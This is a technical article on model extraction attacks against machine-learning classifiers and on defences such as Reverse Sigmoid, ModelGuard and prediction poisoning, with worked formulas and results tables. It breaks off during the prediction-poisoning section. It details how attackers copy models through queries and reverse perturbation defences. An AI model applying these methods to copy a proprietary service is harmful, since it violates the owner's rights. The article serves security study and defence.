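# Defences against model extraction in classifiers, and why they do not carry over to recommender systems

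## How a model is copied through its answers

Model extraction, or model stealing, is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can only send it inputs and read its answers. The attacker collects many input-answer pairs and trains a second model on them until it behaves much like the first. The model under attack is the *target model* and the copy is the *surrogate model*. Papers also call the target a "victim" or "oracle", and the surrogate a "knockoff", "substitute" or "student".

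Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell predictions from models that run on their own machines, usually charging per query. Customers send inputs and receive outputs but cannot see the model's architecture or parameters, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. The outputs expose the model to copying, and the owner cannot withhold them without ending the service. Legal protection is also limited. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) point out in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that models currently count as trade secrets, so an owner whose model leaks loses that protection.

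Copying a model through its answers predates deep learning. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek reverse-engineered linear spam filters in 2005. Image classifiers have since drawn the most attention. Oliynyk and colleagues gathered 97 papers with methods for copying a model's behaviour, and 47 of them describe attacks on image classifiers. Most defences are also designed for classifiers. Owners of recommender systems, which suggest films or products, worry about copying too, but these systems return a ranked list of items rather than probabilities. Whether a classifier defence can protect a recommender therefore depends on what information the defence needs in the model's answer.

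### What a classifier returns

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Internally it computes a score for each class, which can be any real number. A function called softmax then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$y_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier with three classes, cat, fox and dog, might give a photograph the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to about 11.21. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for fox and 0.10 for dog. These are the *posterior probabilities*, and they always sum to 1. The class with the highest probability, here "cat", is the *top label* (papers also write "hard label" or "argmax").

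The owner can choose to return all three numbers or only the word "cat". Attackers can work from top labels alone, but with the full vector they also learn that the target gives fox more than twice the probability of dog, which hints at where the class boundaries lie. Much of the early work assumed that attackers would see the full vector. For example, *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) assumes an interface that returns a complete probability vector for every legitimate query.

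### The procedure

Extraction takes four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a set of inputs, up to a *query budget* of $B$. Money, a quota or the fear of discovery may set this limit.
2. They send each input $x_i$ to the target and receive an answer $y_i$.
3. They store the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. Papers call this collection the transfer set.
4. They train a surrogate $F$, with parameters $w$, to reproduce the stored answers.

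The steps can overlap, because some attackers use a half-trained surrogate to pick the next inputs. For the training itself the usual objective is cross-entropy, which the attacker minimises over $w$:

$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{i,k}\,\log F(x_i; w)_k$$

Here $y_{i,k}$ is the probability the target gave class $k$ for input $i$, and $F(x_i; w)_k$ is the surrogate's probability for the same class. Suppose the surrogate currently gives the photograph 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for fox and 0.2 for dog. Its loss on this example is about 0.91. The lowest possible loss is about 0.85, which the surrogate reaches only by matching the target's three probabilities exactly.

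The gradient of this loss with respect to the surrogate's scores is the surrogate's probabilities minus the target's. In the example, that is −0.16 for cat, +0.06 for fox and +0.10 for dog. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the score for cat and lowers the other two, dog the most. Every probability in the target's answer therefore affects the surrogate a little, so a defender who is willing to alter the answers can influence what the surrogate learns.

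### What the attacker wants the copy for

Some attackers want a free substitute for a paid service, or a copy that they can sell for less. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) judge an attack of this kind by how well the surrogate performs the task for which the owner built the target. They made what they call a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as 30 dollars.

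Other attackers want a local copy of a model so they can prepare a further attack. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, though a person notices little or no change. The standard ways of computing one need the model's gradients, which the owner of a remote model does not reveal. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) instead trained a local copy, or surrogate, computed adversarial examples on it, and sent those to the target. They attacked a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained for them and hosted online, and it misclassified 84.24% of the examples. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%.

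The surrogate behind the MetaMind result classified 81.20% of test digits correctly, while MetaMind reported 94.97% for the target. This gap hardly mattered for making adversarial examples that fooled the target. On a second dataset, of traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues saw no strong correlation between a surrogate's accuracy and how often its adversarial examples fooled the target. A defence that makes surrogates less accurate may therefore do little against an attacker who uses them to make adversarial examples.

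### Where the queries come from

The owner's training data would make the best queries, but the attacker rarely has it. Attacks differ mostly in what they use instead.

**Unrelated natural images.** In the Knockoff Nets attack, the attacker draws ordinary images from a large public collection such as ImageNet and sends them to the target. A bird species classifier will return probabilities over its species even for a picture of a teapot, and a surrogate can learn from such answers. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture, its training data, or even what its classes mean. Orekondy and colleagues found that random images produced a surrogate that performed well, even when its architecture differed from the target's. Choosing the images by reinforcement learning reduced the number of queries needed in some settings.

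**Variants of a few seeds.** Papernot and colleagues took another route, Jacobian-based augmentation. The attacker starts with a small seed set, say ten images of each digit, has the target label them, and trains a rough surrogate. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the surrogate's outputs with respect to its inputs. It shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it raises or lowers the surrogate's output for the class that the target assigned. The attacker shifts every pixel by a fixed step $\lambda$ in the direction that raises this output, adds the new image to the set, queries the target again and retrains:

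$$S_{\rho+1} = \{\,x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\,\} \cup S_\rho$$

$S_\rho$ is the set of inputs in round $\rho$, and $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the target's top label for $x$. The aim is to query the target where the output is changing. Surrogates trained on random noise had learned nothing useful, probably because noise does not resemble the inputs that the target handles.

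The set doubles with each round, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for the first $\sigma$ rounds, then generate new images from only $\kappa$ randomly chosen ones per round. For $n$ seeds and $\rho$ rounds, this reduces the total from $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ to $n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$. With 100 seeds, three rounds of doubling and three rounds of 400 new images require 2,000 queries.

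They designed the method mainly to trace the target's decision boundaries, and accuracy was secondary. Later work supports this. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, reports that copies made this way are much less accurate than copies made by other attacks. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes the method's success as limited to small datasets.

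**Wholly generated inputs.** In a data-free attack, the attacker has no real images and trains a network, called a generator, to produce the queries. The generator may be trained to produce images on which the target is very confident, or on which the target and surrogate disagree. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that two well-known attacks of this type, MAZE and DFME, need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. Oliynyk and colleagues estimate that data-free attacks typically need 100 queries or more for every image in the target's training set, even for images of only 32 by 32 pixels. They doubt that such attacks are a practical threat to complex tasks.

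### What undefended targets gave away

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2020) compared several of these attacks in *Prediction Poisoning* before testing their own defence. They trained six target models and allowed each attack 50,000 queries. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The "top-3 variant", by Mika Juuti and colleagues, is a later form of Jacobian-based augmentation that computes the pixel shifts with respect to several nearby classes.

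| Dataset | Target | Jacobian-based augmentation | Top-3 variant | Knockoff Nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 99.1 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.0 | 38.7 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 92.0 | 28.6 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 72.2 | 5.3 | 39.2 | 51.9 |
| CUB200 (200 bird species) | 80.4 | 6.8 | 21.5 | 65.1 |
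| Caltech256 (256 kinds of object) | 80.0 | 12.5 | 29.5 | 74.6 |

Knockoff Nets did best on every dataset. On digits its surrogate was nearly as good as the target, and on Caltech256 it kept 93% of the target's accuracy. Jacobian-based augmentation did fairly well on digits but very poorly on datasets with many classes.

The experimental conditions favoured the attackers. Their surrogates used the target's own architecture, though Orekondy and colleagues report that other architectures gave similar results. On the four harder datasets, the surrogates also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet or a reduced version of it. The number of queries was also large, at 50,000, which is as many as there are training images in CIFAR-10 and about twice as many as in Caltech256.

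These figures are dated, since the targets were LeNet and VGG-16, which were already old designs in 2020. The attacks are less dated. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses Knockoff Nets and plain training on the returned probabilities as its two extraction methods.

### Text classifiers

The procedure also works on text. A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative returns a probability vector for each sentence, and the attacker can store and imitate that vector in the same way. In *Thieves of Sesame Street* (2020), Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues extracted models built on BERT, a language model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) lists this paper among the attacks on text models. Jacobian-based augmentation carries over badly to text, however, because an attacker cannot shift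 a word by a tenth of a unit as they can the brightness of a pixel.

The evidence is mixed for models that write text. Zhao and colleagues cite work that replicated performance like that of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, with minimal resources. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a study by Arnav Gudibande and others in which open models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but remained far behind it in factual accuracy. How good a copy appears can therefore depend on whether style or accuracy is measured.

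### Measuring a copy

The two common measures are accuracy and agreement. Accuracy is the share of $N$ test inputs for which the surrogate $\hat{f}$ gives the correct label $y_i$. Agreement, which most papers call fidelity, is the share for which it gives the same label as the target $f$, right or wrong:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat{f}(x_i) = y_i\big) \qquad \text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\hat{f}(x_i) = f(x_i)\big)$$

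The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Two models that each get 90 of 100 images right may agree on only 80 of them, if their mistakes fall on different images. A third measure, transferability, is used for attackers who want adversarial examples. It is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the target. Oliynyk and colleagues advise against comparing transferability scores across papers, because the size of the alterations varies so much between them.

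Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) show in *Attackers Can Do Better* how far a surrogate's accuracy can differ from its agreement with the target. They trained three target models on CIFAR-10 and ran 180 attack set-ups against each, in which the target returned only its top label. In one case the target, a small network, was 91.76% accurate. The surrogate, a larger network already trained on ImageNet and then given 45,000 of the target's labels, reached 96.29% accuracy but agreed with the target on only 91.95% of the test images.

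Surrogates learn a target's correct answers far more readily than its mistakes. In the most extreme case, the surrogate matched 98.44% of the target's correct predictions and 21.13% of its wrong ones. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the target's accuracy limits the agreement an attacker can reach, so better models are easier to copy faithfully. The pattern is clear, although "limits" is slightly too strong, because one surrogate's agreement of 91.95% is just above the target's accuracy of 91.76%.

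The same experiments show how much the attacker's data matters. With 45,000 queries from CIFAR-10 itself, surrogates of one architecture agreed with the three targets on 92 to 95% of test images. With the same number of queries, agreement fell to 88 to 92% when the queries were images of the same ten classes from another collection, and to 74 to 79% when they were artificial images from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Oliynyk and colleagues call the attack with artificial images the first effective data-free attack with a query budget smaller than the target's training set. It is data-free only in the sense that the attacker sent no real photographs, because the generator's makers had trained it on a great many. An attacker who relies on artificial images can also badly overestimate how closely the surrogate matches its target. One surrogate agreed with its target on 97.5% of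 held-out artificial images but on only 74% of real ones.

### How much the attack literature can tell a defender

It is hard to say which attack is strongest today, because attacks can be compared fairly only when the attackers start with similar knowledge. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 papers on image classifiers into 24 possible situations, according to what the attacker knows about the target's data, outputs and architecture. A quarter of the situations had no papers, and none had more than 11. The CIFAR-10 dataset appears in 38 of the 47 papers, and no paper attacks a vision transformer or any of the other more advanced architectures that Oliynyk and colleagues looked for. Zhao and colleagues add that researchers cannot yet determine from theory how extractable a model is under given constraints.

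Query budgets are another weakness of these experiments, most of which use between 10,000 and 50,000 queries. In a survey of practitioners that Oliynyk and colleagues cite, most deployed models accept no outside queries, and some accept fewer than 1,000 or fewer than 100, although unlimited access was the second most common reply. A tight limit does not guarantee protection, since the surrogates just described agreed with their targets on 81 to 83% of test images after only 1,000 queries from CIFAR-10. At that limit, protection depends on the attacker lacking suitable data, which the owner does not control.

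### What a defender is trying to do

A defender has two aims that pull against each other. The first is *utility*: the answers must remain useful to ordinary customers. The second is that a surrogate trained on those answers should be poor. Orekondy and colleagues measure utility in two ways, by the accuracy of the defended model and by how far each returned vector $\tilde{y}$ lies from the honest one $y$. One common distance adds up the absolute changes, and the defender keeps it below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$:

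$$\lVert y - \tilde{y} \rVert_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} |y_k - \tilde{y}_k| \le \varepsilon$$

They judge the second aim by the surrogate's accuracy on the same test set. The defender in their setting does not know which queries come from an attacker or which attack is being used.

The defences fall into two main families. *Detection* leaves the answers alone and watches the queries, looking for a pattern that ordinary customers would not produce. It works only if the attacker's queries do look different, and Orekondy and colleagues object that this assumes a lot about the attacker. Jacobian-based augmentation leaves such a pattern by construction, because every new image lies one fixed step from an old one. Photographs from a public collection have no such built-in relation to one another. (Watermarking, which Zhao and colleagues also list among the defences, serves a different purpose: it helps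 an owner recognise a copy afterwards.)

*Output perturbation* changes the answer before the customer sees it. The mildest forms round the probabilities or withhold the small ones, and stronger forms replace them with false numbers. For the photograph above, the defender might return 0.50 for cat, 0.10 for fox and 0.40 for dog. The changes to the probabilities add up to 0.60, out of a possible 2. A customer who wants only the top label still gets "cat", but a surrogate trained on the full vector learns a false resemblance to a dog. A perturbation meant to leave the top label unchanged is an *accuracy-preserving defence*. It works only if the answer contains numbers to falsify and the attacker uses them.

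## Reverse Sigmoid: misleading probabilities under an unchanged label

Reverse Sigmoid is an output perturbation that lowers the probability of the top label and raises the probabilities of unlikely classes, while trying to keep the top label unchanged. Lee, Edwards and colleagues designed it in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) as an extra layer that an owner can add to a finished classifier. The defence assumes that the attacker sees the whole probability vector and trains on it. Lee and colleagues knew that an attacker could discard the probabilities and train on the top label alone. They wanted to make that the attacker's best option, because learning from labels alone takes more queries.

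### Computing the false probabilities

The design starts from the loss that the attacker minimises. Suppose the surrogate already matches the target exactly. Its cross-entropy against the returned vector $\tilde{y}$ is then $-\sum_k \tilde{y}_k \log y_k$, which grows as the returned vector moves weight towards classes that the target considers unlikely. A defender who wants this loss to be high should therefore take probability from the top class and give it to the others. Taken to the limit, this would mean returning nearly the same numbers for every input, and customers would learn nothing from them beyond the top label. Reverse Sigmoid is a milder version, in which the change depends on the honest probability. It treats each class separately:

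1. Convert the probability $y_k$ into a pseudo-logit, $s^{-1}(y_k) = \ln\frac{y_k}{1-y_k}$. This is positive above one half and negative below it, and it spreads out the values that crowd together near 0 and 1. It is only a "pseudo" logit because the true score that went into the softmax cannot be worked out from one probability alone.
2. Multiply by $\gamma$, which sets how quickly the perturbation grows as the probability moves away from one half.
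3. Pass the result through the sigmoid function, $s(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$, which brings it back between 0 and 1, and subtract one half. Likely classes now have a positive number and unlikely classes a negative one.
4. Multiply by $\beta$ and subtract the result from the honest probability. No class can lose or gain more than $\beta/2$ at this step.
5. Multiply all the results by a number $\alpha$ that makes them sum to 1 again.

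In one line:

$$\tilde{y}_k = \alpha\left[\,y_k - \beta\left(s\big(\gamma\, s^{-1}(y_k)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

With $\beta = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, an honest answer of (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) changes as follows:

| Honest probability | Pseudo-logit | Times γ | Sigmoid minus ½ | After subtraction | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.44 | 0.108 | 0.824 | 0.73 |
| 0.07 | −2.59 | −0.52 | −0.127 | 0.159 | 0.14 |
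| 0.03 | −3.48 | −0.70 | −0.167 | 0.147 | 0.13 |

The top label is still first, but a surrogate that perfectly matched the target's true output would now have a loss of 0.91 on this example. It could reduce the loss to 0.77 by moving away from that output, and ordinary training will push it in that direction.

With these settings, the curve that links honest to returned probabilities falls until the honest probability reaches about 0.03, then rises, and falls again close to 1. Before normalisation, 0.03 becomes 0.147 but 0.001 becomes 0.210, so a much less likely class receives a higher number. The defence turns an honest answer of (0.90, 0.099, 0.001) into roughly (0.68, 0.14, 0.17), which puts the second and third classes in the wrong order.

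The same bend makes the formula hard to undo. Original probabilities of 0.001 and 0.15 both become 0.210, so an attacker who sees 0.210 cannot tell which one the target computed. Lee and colleagues count up to $2^K$ possible sets of original probabilities for an answer with $K$ classes. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the original probabilities must sum to 1, which rules out many combinations.

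### Results against an ordinary attacker

Lee and colleagues tested the defence on five image datasets and on IMDB film reviews. Their attacker knew the target's architecture and had 19,200 queries, drawn from the same dataset as the target's training data. To supply the image queries, they held back a third of each training set, which made the targets slightly less accurate. They then searched for the settings that changed the probabilities least while still reducing the surrogate's accuracy by at least 20%.

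The table shows agreement with the undefended model. "Defended service" is how often the perturbed answer keeps the original top label. The last column is for a simpler defence that adds random noise but keeps the classes in their original order.

| Dataset | Surrogate, no defence | Defended service | Surrogate, Reverse Sigmoid | Surrogate, order-preserving noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
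| FashionMNIST | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| STL-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| IMDB | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Reverse Sigmoid hurt the surrogate on every dataset. It worked best when the target was good: on CIFAR-10, the gap in accuracy between the defended service and its copy was 37 percentage points for a target with 75% accuracy and one point for a target with 24%. Accurate models tend to be confident, and the perturbation is largest for confident answers. (A copy of a very poor model also has little accuracy left to lose.)

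Order-preserving noise worked nearly as well as Reverse Sigmoid on CIFAR-10 but had no effect on FashionMNIST. Plain random noise could hurt customers more than the attacker. With random noise on MNIST, the service returned the original label only 60% of the time, while the surrogate agreed with the original model 98% of the time.

Random errors point in different directions, so they largely cancel out when a surrogate trains on thousands of answers. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, prove a version of this for a two-class linear classifier that returns only labels. After $n$ queries, the attacker's error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, both without a defence and when the owner flips each label at random with a fixed probability below one half. Shifting the decision boundary by a constant amount works much better, because the attacker learns the shifted boundary and more queries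 do not help. The attacker's error stays about as large as the share of labels that the shift changes for ordinary users.

### The cost to users

Customers who want only the top label lose little. Accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.73 on CIFAR-10 and stayed the same to two decimal places on the other five datasets. The defence does much more harm to customers who use the probabilities. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Between the original and returned probabilities, it was 0.48 nats on IMDB, 1.26 on CIFAR-10 and 3.27 on MNIST.

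Lee and colleagues also report the mean absolute error per class, and note that it is below 0.2 on most datasets. This sounds small, but since the total change cannot exceed 2, the average over ten classes can never exceed 0.2. The 0.17 they report for MNIST means a total change of about 1.7, close to the maximum. (Their figure for CIFAR-10, 0.48, is above the limit for ten classes, so it is either a mistake or the result of a different calculation.)

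The damage is this large because every unlikely class gains some probability. Suppose a classifier gives 0.9999 to one of ten classes and divides the remainder equally among the others. With $\beta = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the defence returns 0.23 for the near-certain class and about 0.09 for each of the other nine. A customer who acts only on confident predictions could not use that answer.

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, compared defences at equal total change to the probabilities, and found that this change grew faster under Reverse Sigmoid than under any other defence they tried. They object to judging a defence by accuracy alone, since an owner can keep every top label and still destroy the information in the probabilities by flattening them. When they limited the average total change to 0.5, a CIFAR-10 surrogate trained on Reverse Sigmoid answers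 had an error rate of 9.3%, the same as with random noise and barely above the 9.0% for a surrogate of an undefended model. On CUB200, the surrogate's error rate was higher with random noise (50.7%) than with Reverse Sigmoid (45.9%).

A similar trade-off may explain conflicting results on text. For IMDB reviews the mean absolute error was 0.39 per class, enough to turn a 95% positive rating into 56%. The top label is unchanged, but the surrogate has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues tried Reverse Sigmoid on a classifier that detects toxic comments, with 1,000 to 5,000 queries and a range of perturbation strengths, and found that the attacker could rebuild the classifier about as well as if there were no defence. With two classes and $\beta$ below 1, the returned probability normally stays on the same side of one half as the original. A surrogate can therefore still learn where the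 boundary lies, unless the owner pushes the returned probabilities very close to one half.

### When the top label changes

Reverse Sigmoid is meant to preserve accuracy, and Lee and colleagues list an unchanged top label among their requirements, but no step of the formula enforces it. The defended CIFAR-10 service agreed with the original on only 85% of images. The label is safe when one class dominates, but when the target spreads its probability across several classes, a class with a probability near zero can overtake them. With the settings used above, a top class at 0.25 becomes 0.288 before normalisation, while a class at one in a million becomes 0.308. The target is often wrong in such cases anyway, which may be why changing 15% of the labels reduced accuracy by only two points.

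A later variant avoids most of these cases. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* proposes a defence called Deception, which multiplies the Reverse Sigmoid perturbation by a switch:

$$\tilde{y}_k = \alpha\left[\,y_k - \beta \cdot s\big(1000\,(y_{\max} - \tau)\big)\left(s\big(\gamma\, s^{-1}(y_k)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_{\max}$ is the highest unperturbed probability and $\tau$ is a threshold, set equal to $\beta$. The factor of 1,000 makes the switch abrupt, so the customer receives the unperturbed vector when $y_{\max}$ is below $\tau$ and the Reverse Sigmoid vector when it is above. The formula therefore perturbs the confident answers, although the paper's text describes adding little noise to them.

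Deception needs no second model and takes about 0.1 milliseconds per query, so it suits compressed networks on phones and other small devices. With the total change to the probabilities limited to 0.9 and the service's error allowed to rise by at most one percentage point, Deception raised the error of CIFAR-100 surrogates from 56.9% to 70.3%, while Reverse Sigmoid raised it to 64.2%. On CIFAR-10, Deception raised the error less, from 18.0% to 21.9%. The tests used the Knockoff Nets, MAZE and DFME attacks, none of which tries to recover the unaltered probabilities.

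### Attackers who know about the defence

Lee and colleagues did consider attackers who know the formula and its settings. They tried three countermeasures on CIFAR-10, where an attacker who took the false probabilities at face value reached an agreement of 0.40:

- Adding the same Reverse Sigmoid layer to the surrogate, so that its perturbed output should match the target's, gave an agreement of 0.10. That is no better than guessing among ten classes.
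- Training with squared error instead of cross-entropy gave 0.18.
- Learning to invert the perturbation gave 0.22. For this, Lee and colleagues trained a small neural network on 16,670 pairs of honest and perturbed answers. It recovered part of the lost information, and less of it where the perturbation was larger.

All three informed attackers did worse than the uninformed one. Since an informed attacker can always fall back on the uninformed attack, these results show mainly that the attackers' countermeasures were poor, although the paper presents them as a sign of the defence's robustness.

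Later attacks were better at recovering the original probabilities, and they did not need unperturbed answers from the target. In D-DAE, the attacker trains several small models and applies the known perturbation to their outputs, which yields as many pairs of original and perturbed vectors as the attacker wants. The attacker then trains a network on these pairs to reverse the perturbation, applies it to the target's answers, and trains the surrogate on the recovered probabilities.

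The attacker may not need to know which defence the owner uses. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) adds a detection stage that infers the defence from the distribution of the returned answers. A generative model then restores the answers. This improved the accuracy of surrogates by up to 82.42% against four defences and showed promise against commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++. *BESA* (2025) extends the idea to encoders, which return a long vector of features instead of class probabilities. Restoring these vectors improved existing attacks by up to 24.63%.

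*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) considers the best possible recovery. If the attacker wants the smallest average squared error, the best guess is the mean of all the honest vectors that could have produced the answer they see. An attacker could approximate this mean with a huge table of honest vectors and their perturbed versions, by averaging the honest vectors from every entry that matches the answer. Tang and colleagues call this the Bayes attack. A complete table is infeasible, so they built a partial one with a million entries.

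They tested it with 50,000 Knockoff Nets queries and surrogates with the same architecture as the target. The table gives the surrogate's test accuracy as a percentage. "Best attack" is the most successful of 12 combinations of query method and training method, including recovery. "Rounding" rounds each probability to one decimal place. The last column shows Tang and colleagues' own defence.

| Dataset | No defence, best attack | Reverse Sigmoid, answers taken at face value | Reverse Sigmoid, best attack | Rounding, best attack | ModelGuard-S, best attack |
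|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.00 | 76.92 | 82.81 | 81.76 | 75.17 |
| CUB200 | 71.28 | 57.71 | 71.35 | 66.33 | 55.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.96 | 62.80 | 65.44 | 64.83 | 59.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.86 | 84.86 | 86.58 | 87.37 | 85.36 |

Recovery removed nearly all of Reverse Sigmoid's protection. On CUB200, the surrogate trained on recovered answers was as good as one trained on unaltered answers.

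The test favoured the attacker because Tang and colleagues filled the partial table with vectors sampled near the target's true answers, which a real attacker does not have. They reply that the attacker cannot tell which entry belongs to which query, and that they spread the samples widely, but the table still contains information that the defence is meant to hide. D-DAE does not need this information, and it recovered less, with surrogates reaching 80.76% on Caltech256 and 61.41% on CUB200.

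The perturbation was also much weaker than in the original experiments. Tang and colleagues capped the total change at about 1.0, which on Caltech256 meant setting $\beta$ to 0.008. With 256 classes, this still moves half of the probability away from a confident top label, because each of the other 255 classes gains up to 0.004. But the curve now bends only at an original probability of about 0.0002. An attacker can invert it without ambiguity above that point, and confusing two classes that are both below it hardly matters. Tang and colleagues found that Reverse Sigmoid and the other older perturbations resisted the Bayes attack only at large total changes, for example above 1.5. The 2018 settings, with a total change of about 1.7 on MNIST, might therefore resist the attack, but few customers who need probabilities would accept them.

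### Withholding information instead of misleading

Recovery works on a misleading answer because the answer still encodes the true probabilities. Tang and colleagues saw this in one of their own defences, ModelGuard-W, which chooses the most damaging false vector within a fixed limit on the total change. On Caltech256, it held surrogates to 56.02% when the attacker used the answers as given, but only to 80.83% after recovery.

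Their second defence, ModelGuard-S, removes information instead. It rests on a lower bound for the attacker's reconstruction error. Let $Y$ stand for the honest answers to $B$ queries with $K$ classes each, $\tilde{Y}$ for the returned answers and $\hat{Y}$ for the attacker's reconstruction of $Y$. Whatever recovery method the attacker uses,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{Y} - Y \rVert_2^2 \;\ge\; \frac{BK}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{BK}\,h(Y \mid \tilde{Y})\right)$$

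The term $h(Y \mid \tilde{Y})$ is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the original probabilities $Y$ remain to someone who has seen the returned probabilities $\tilde{Y}$. Strictly, the calculation should leave out one class, since its probability follows from the others. A defender who keeps this uncertainty high does not need to guess how the attacker will try to recover the original probabilities.

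ModelGuard-S returns the same reply for many different honest answers. For each top label, it keeps an ordered list of stored vectors, and it answers a query with the first one whose total distance from the honest answer is at most $\varepsilon$. If there is none, it adds the honest answer to the end of the list and returns that. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the list for "cat" begins with (0.66, 0.24, 0.10). A photograph with the honest answer (0.80, 0.05, 0.15) lies at a distance of 0.38, so the customer receives (0.66, 0.24, 0.10). Every other photograph labelled "cat" within the limit gets the same reply, so customers cannot distinguish these photographs by any calculation on the replies.

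Returning the nearest stored vector would be more accurate, but it would leak information. As the list grew, the reply to a repeated query could change, which would reveal that the unperturbed answer lay near the border between two stored vectors. When Tang and colleagues tried this version on Caltech256 and sent 50,000 queries twice, 2,335 replies changed. Averaging the two replies cut the attacker's reconstruction error on those queries from 0.300 to 0.193. Returning the first match avoids this leak because it gives the same reply every time. They rejected random perturbations for the same reason, since an attacker with enough queries can send an input repeatedly and average out the noise.

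Rounding also merges different answers, but too few to hinder extraction much. A vector such as (0.12, 0.31, 0.26, 0.31) becomes (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), but the number of possible replies remains very large. This is why rounding had little effect in the experiments, reducing the best attack's accuracy by about one point on Caltech256 and five on CUB200.

ModelGuard-S adds almost nothing to the response time and never changes the top label. Tang and colleagues found that customers could still use the highest probability to recognise out-of-distribution images well with $\varepsilon$ up to 0.75, below the 1.0 used in the table. The defence cut the best attack's accuracy by nearly 16 points on CUB200 but by only 2.5 on CIFAR-10, where there are just ten classes and the top label alone is enough to train a good copy.

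## Prediction poisoning: answers chosen to misdirect the attacker's training

For each query, prediction poisoning computes the false answer that should most misdirect the attacker's next training step. Reverse Sigmoid, by contrast, applies the same curve to every answer, regardless of the effect on the attacker's training. Orekondy and colleagues call their version of prediction poisoning MAD, for "maximising angular deviation". MAD assumes that the attacker trains on the full probability vector by gradient descent. The owner can add MAD to a finished classifier without retraining it and sets only one number, the limit $\varepsilon$ on the total change to the probabilities.

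### How an answer steers a training step

Suppose the surrogate $F$ has $D$ parameters, collected in $w$. With the cross-entropy loss, the attacker's training step on one query moves the parameters in the direction

$$u = -\nabla_w L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k\,\nabla_w \log F(x;w)_k = G^\top y$$

$G$ is the Jacobian of the surrogate's log-probabilities with respect to its parameters, with $K$ rows and $D$ columns. Row $k$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the surrogate's log-probability for class $k$ fastest. The training step is a sum of these rows, weighted by the probabilities that the target returned. If the owner returns $\tilde{y}$ instead of $y$, the attacker moves along $G^\top\tilde{y}$. This is linear in $\tilde{y}$, so an owner who knows $G$ can predict exactly how each false answer would change the step.

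MAD looks for the answer that turns the step furthest from its honest direction:

$$\max_{\tilde{y}} \left\lVert \frac{G^\top\tilde{y}}{\lVert G^\top\tilde{y}\rVert_2} - \frac{G^\top y}{\lVert G^\top y\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2^2$$

This quantity equals $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two steps. It is 0 when they point the same way and 4 when they are opposite. The returned numbers must still sum to 1 and stay within the limit $\varepsilon$. A variant called MAD-argmax also requires the top label to stay the same. Plain MAD does not, so it is not an accuracy-preserving defence. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) classes it as "accuracy-constrained", because the owner gives up some accuracy for more protection.

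The owner cannot compute the true $G$ because it depends on the parameters of the attacker's surrogate, which the owner never sees. Instead, the owner approximates $G$ using their own network with randomly initialised parameters.

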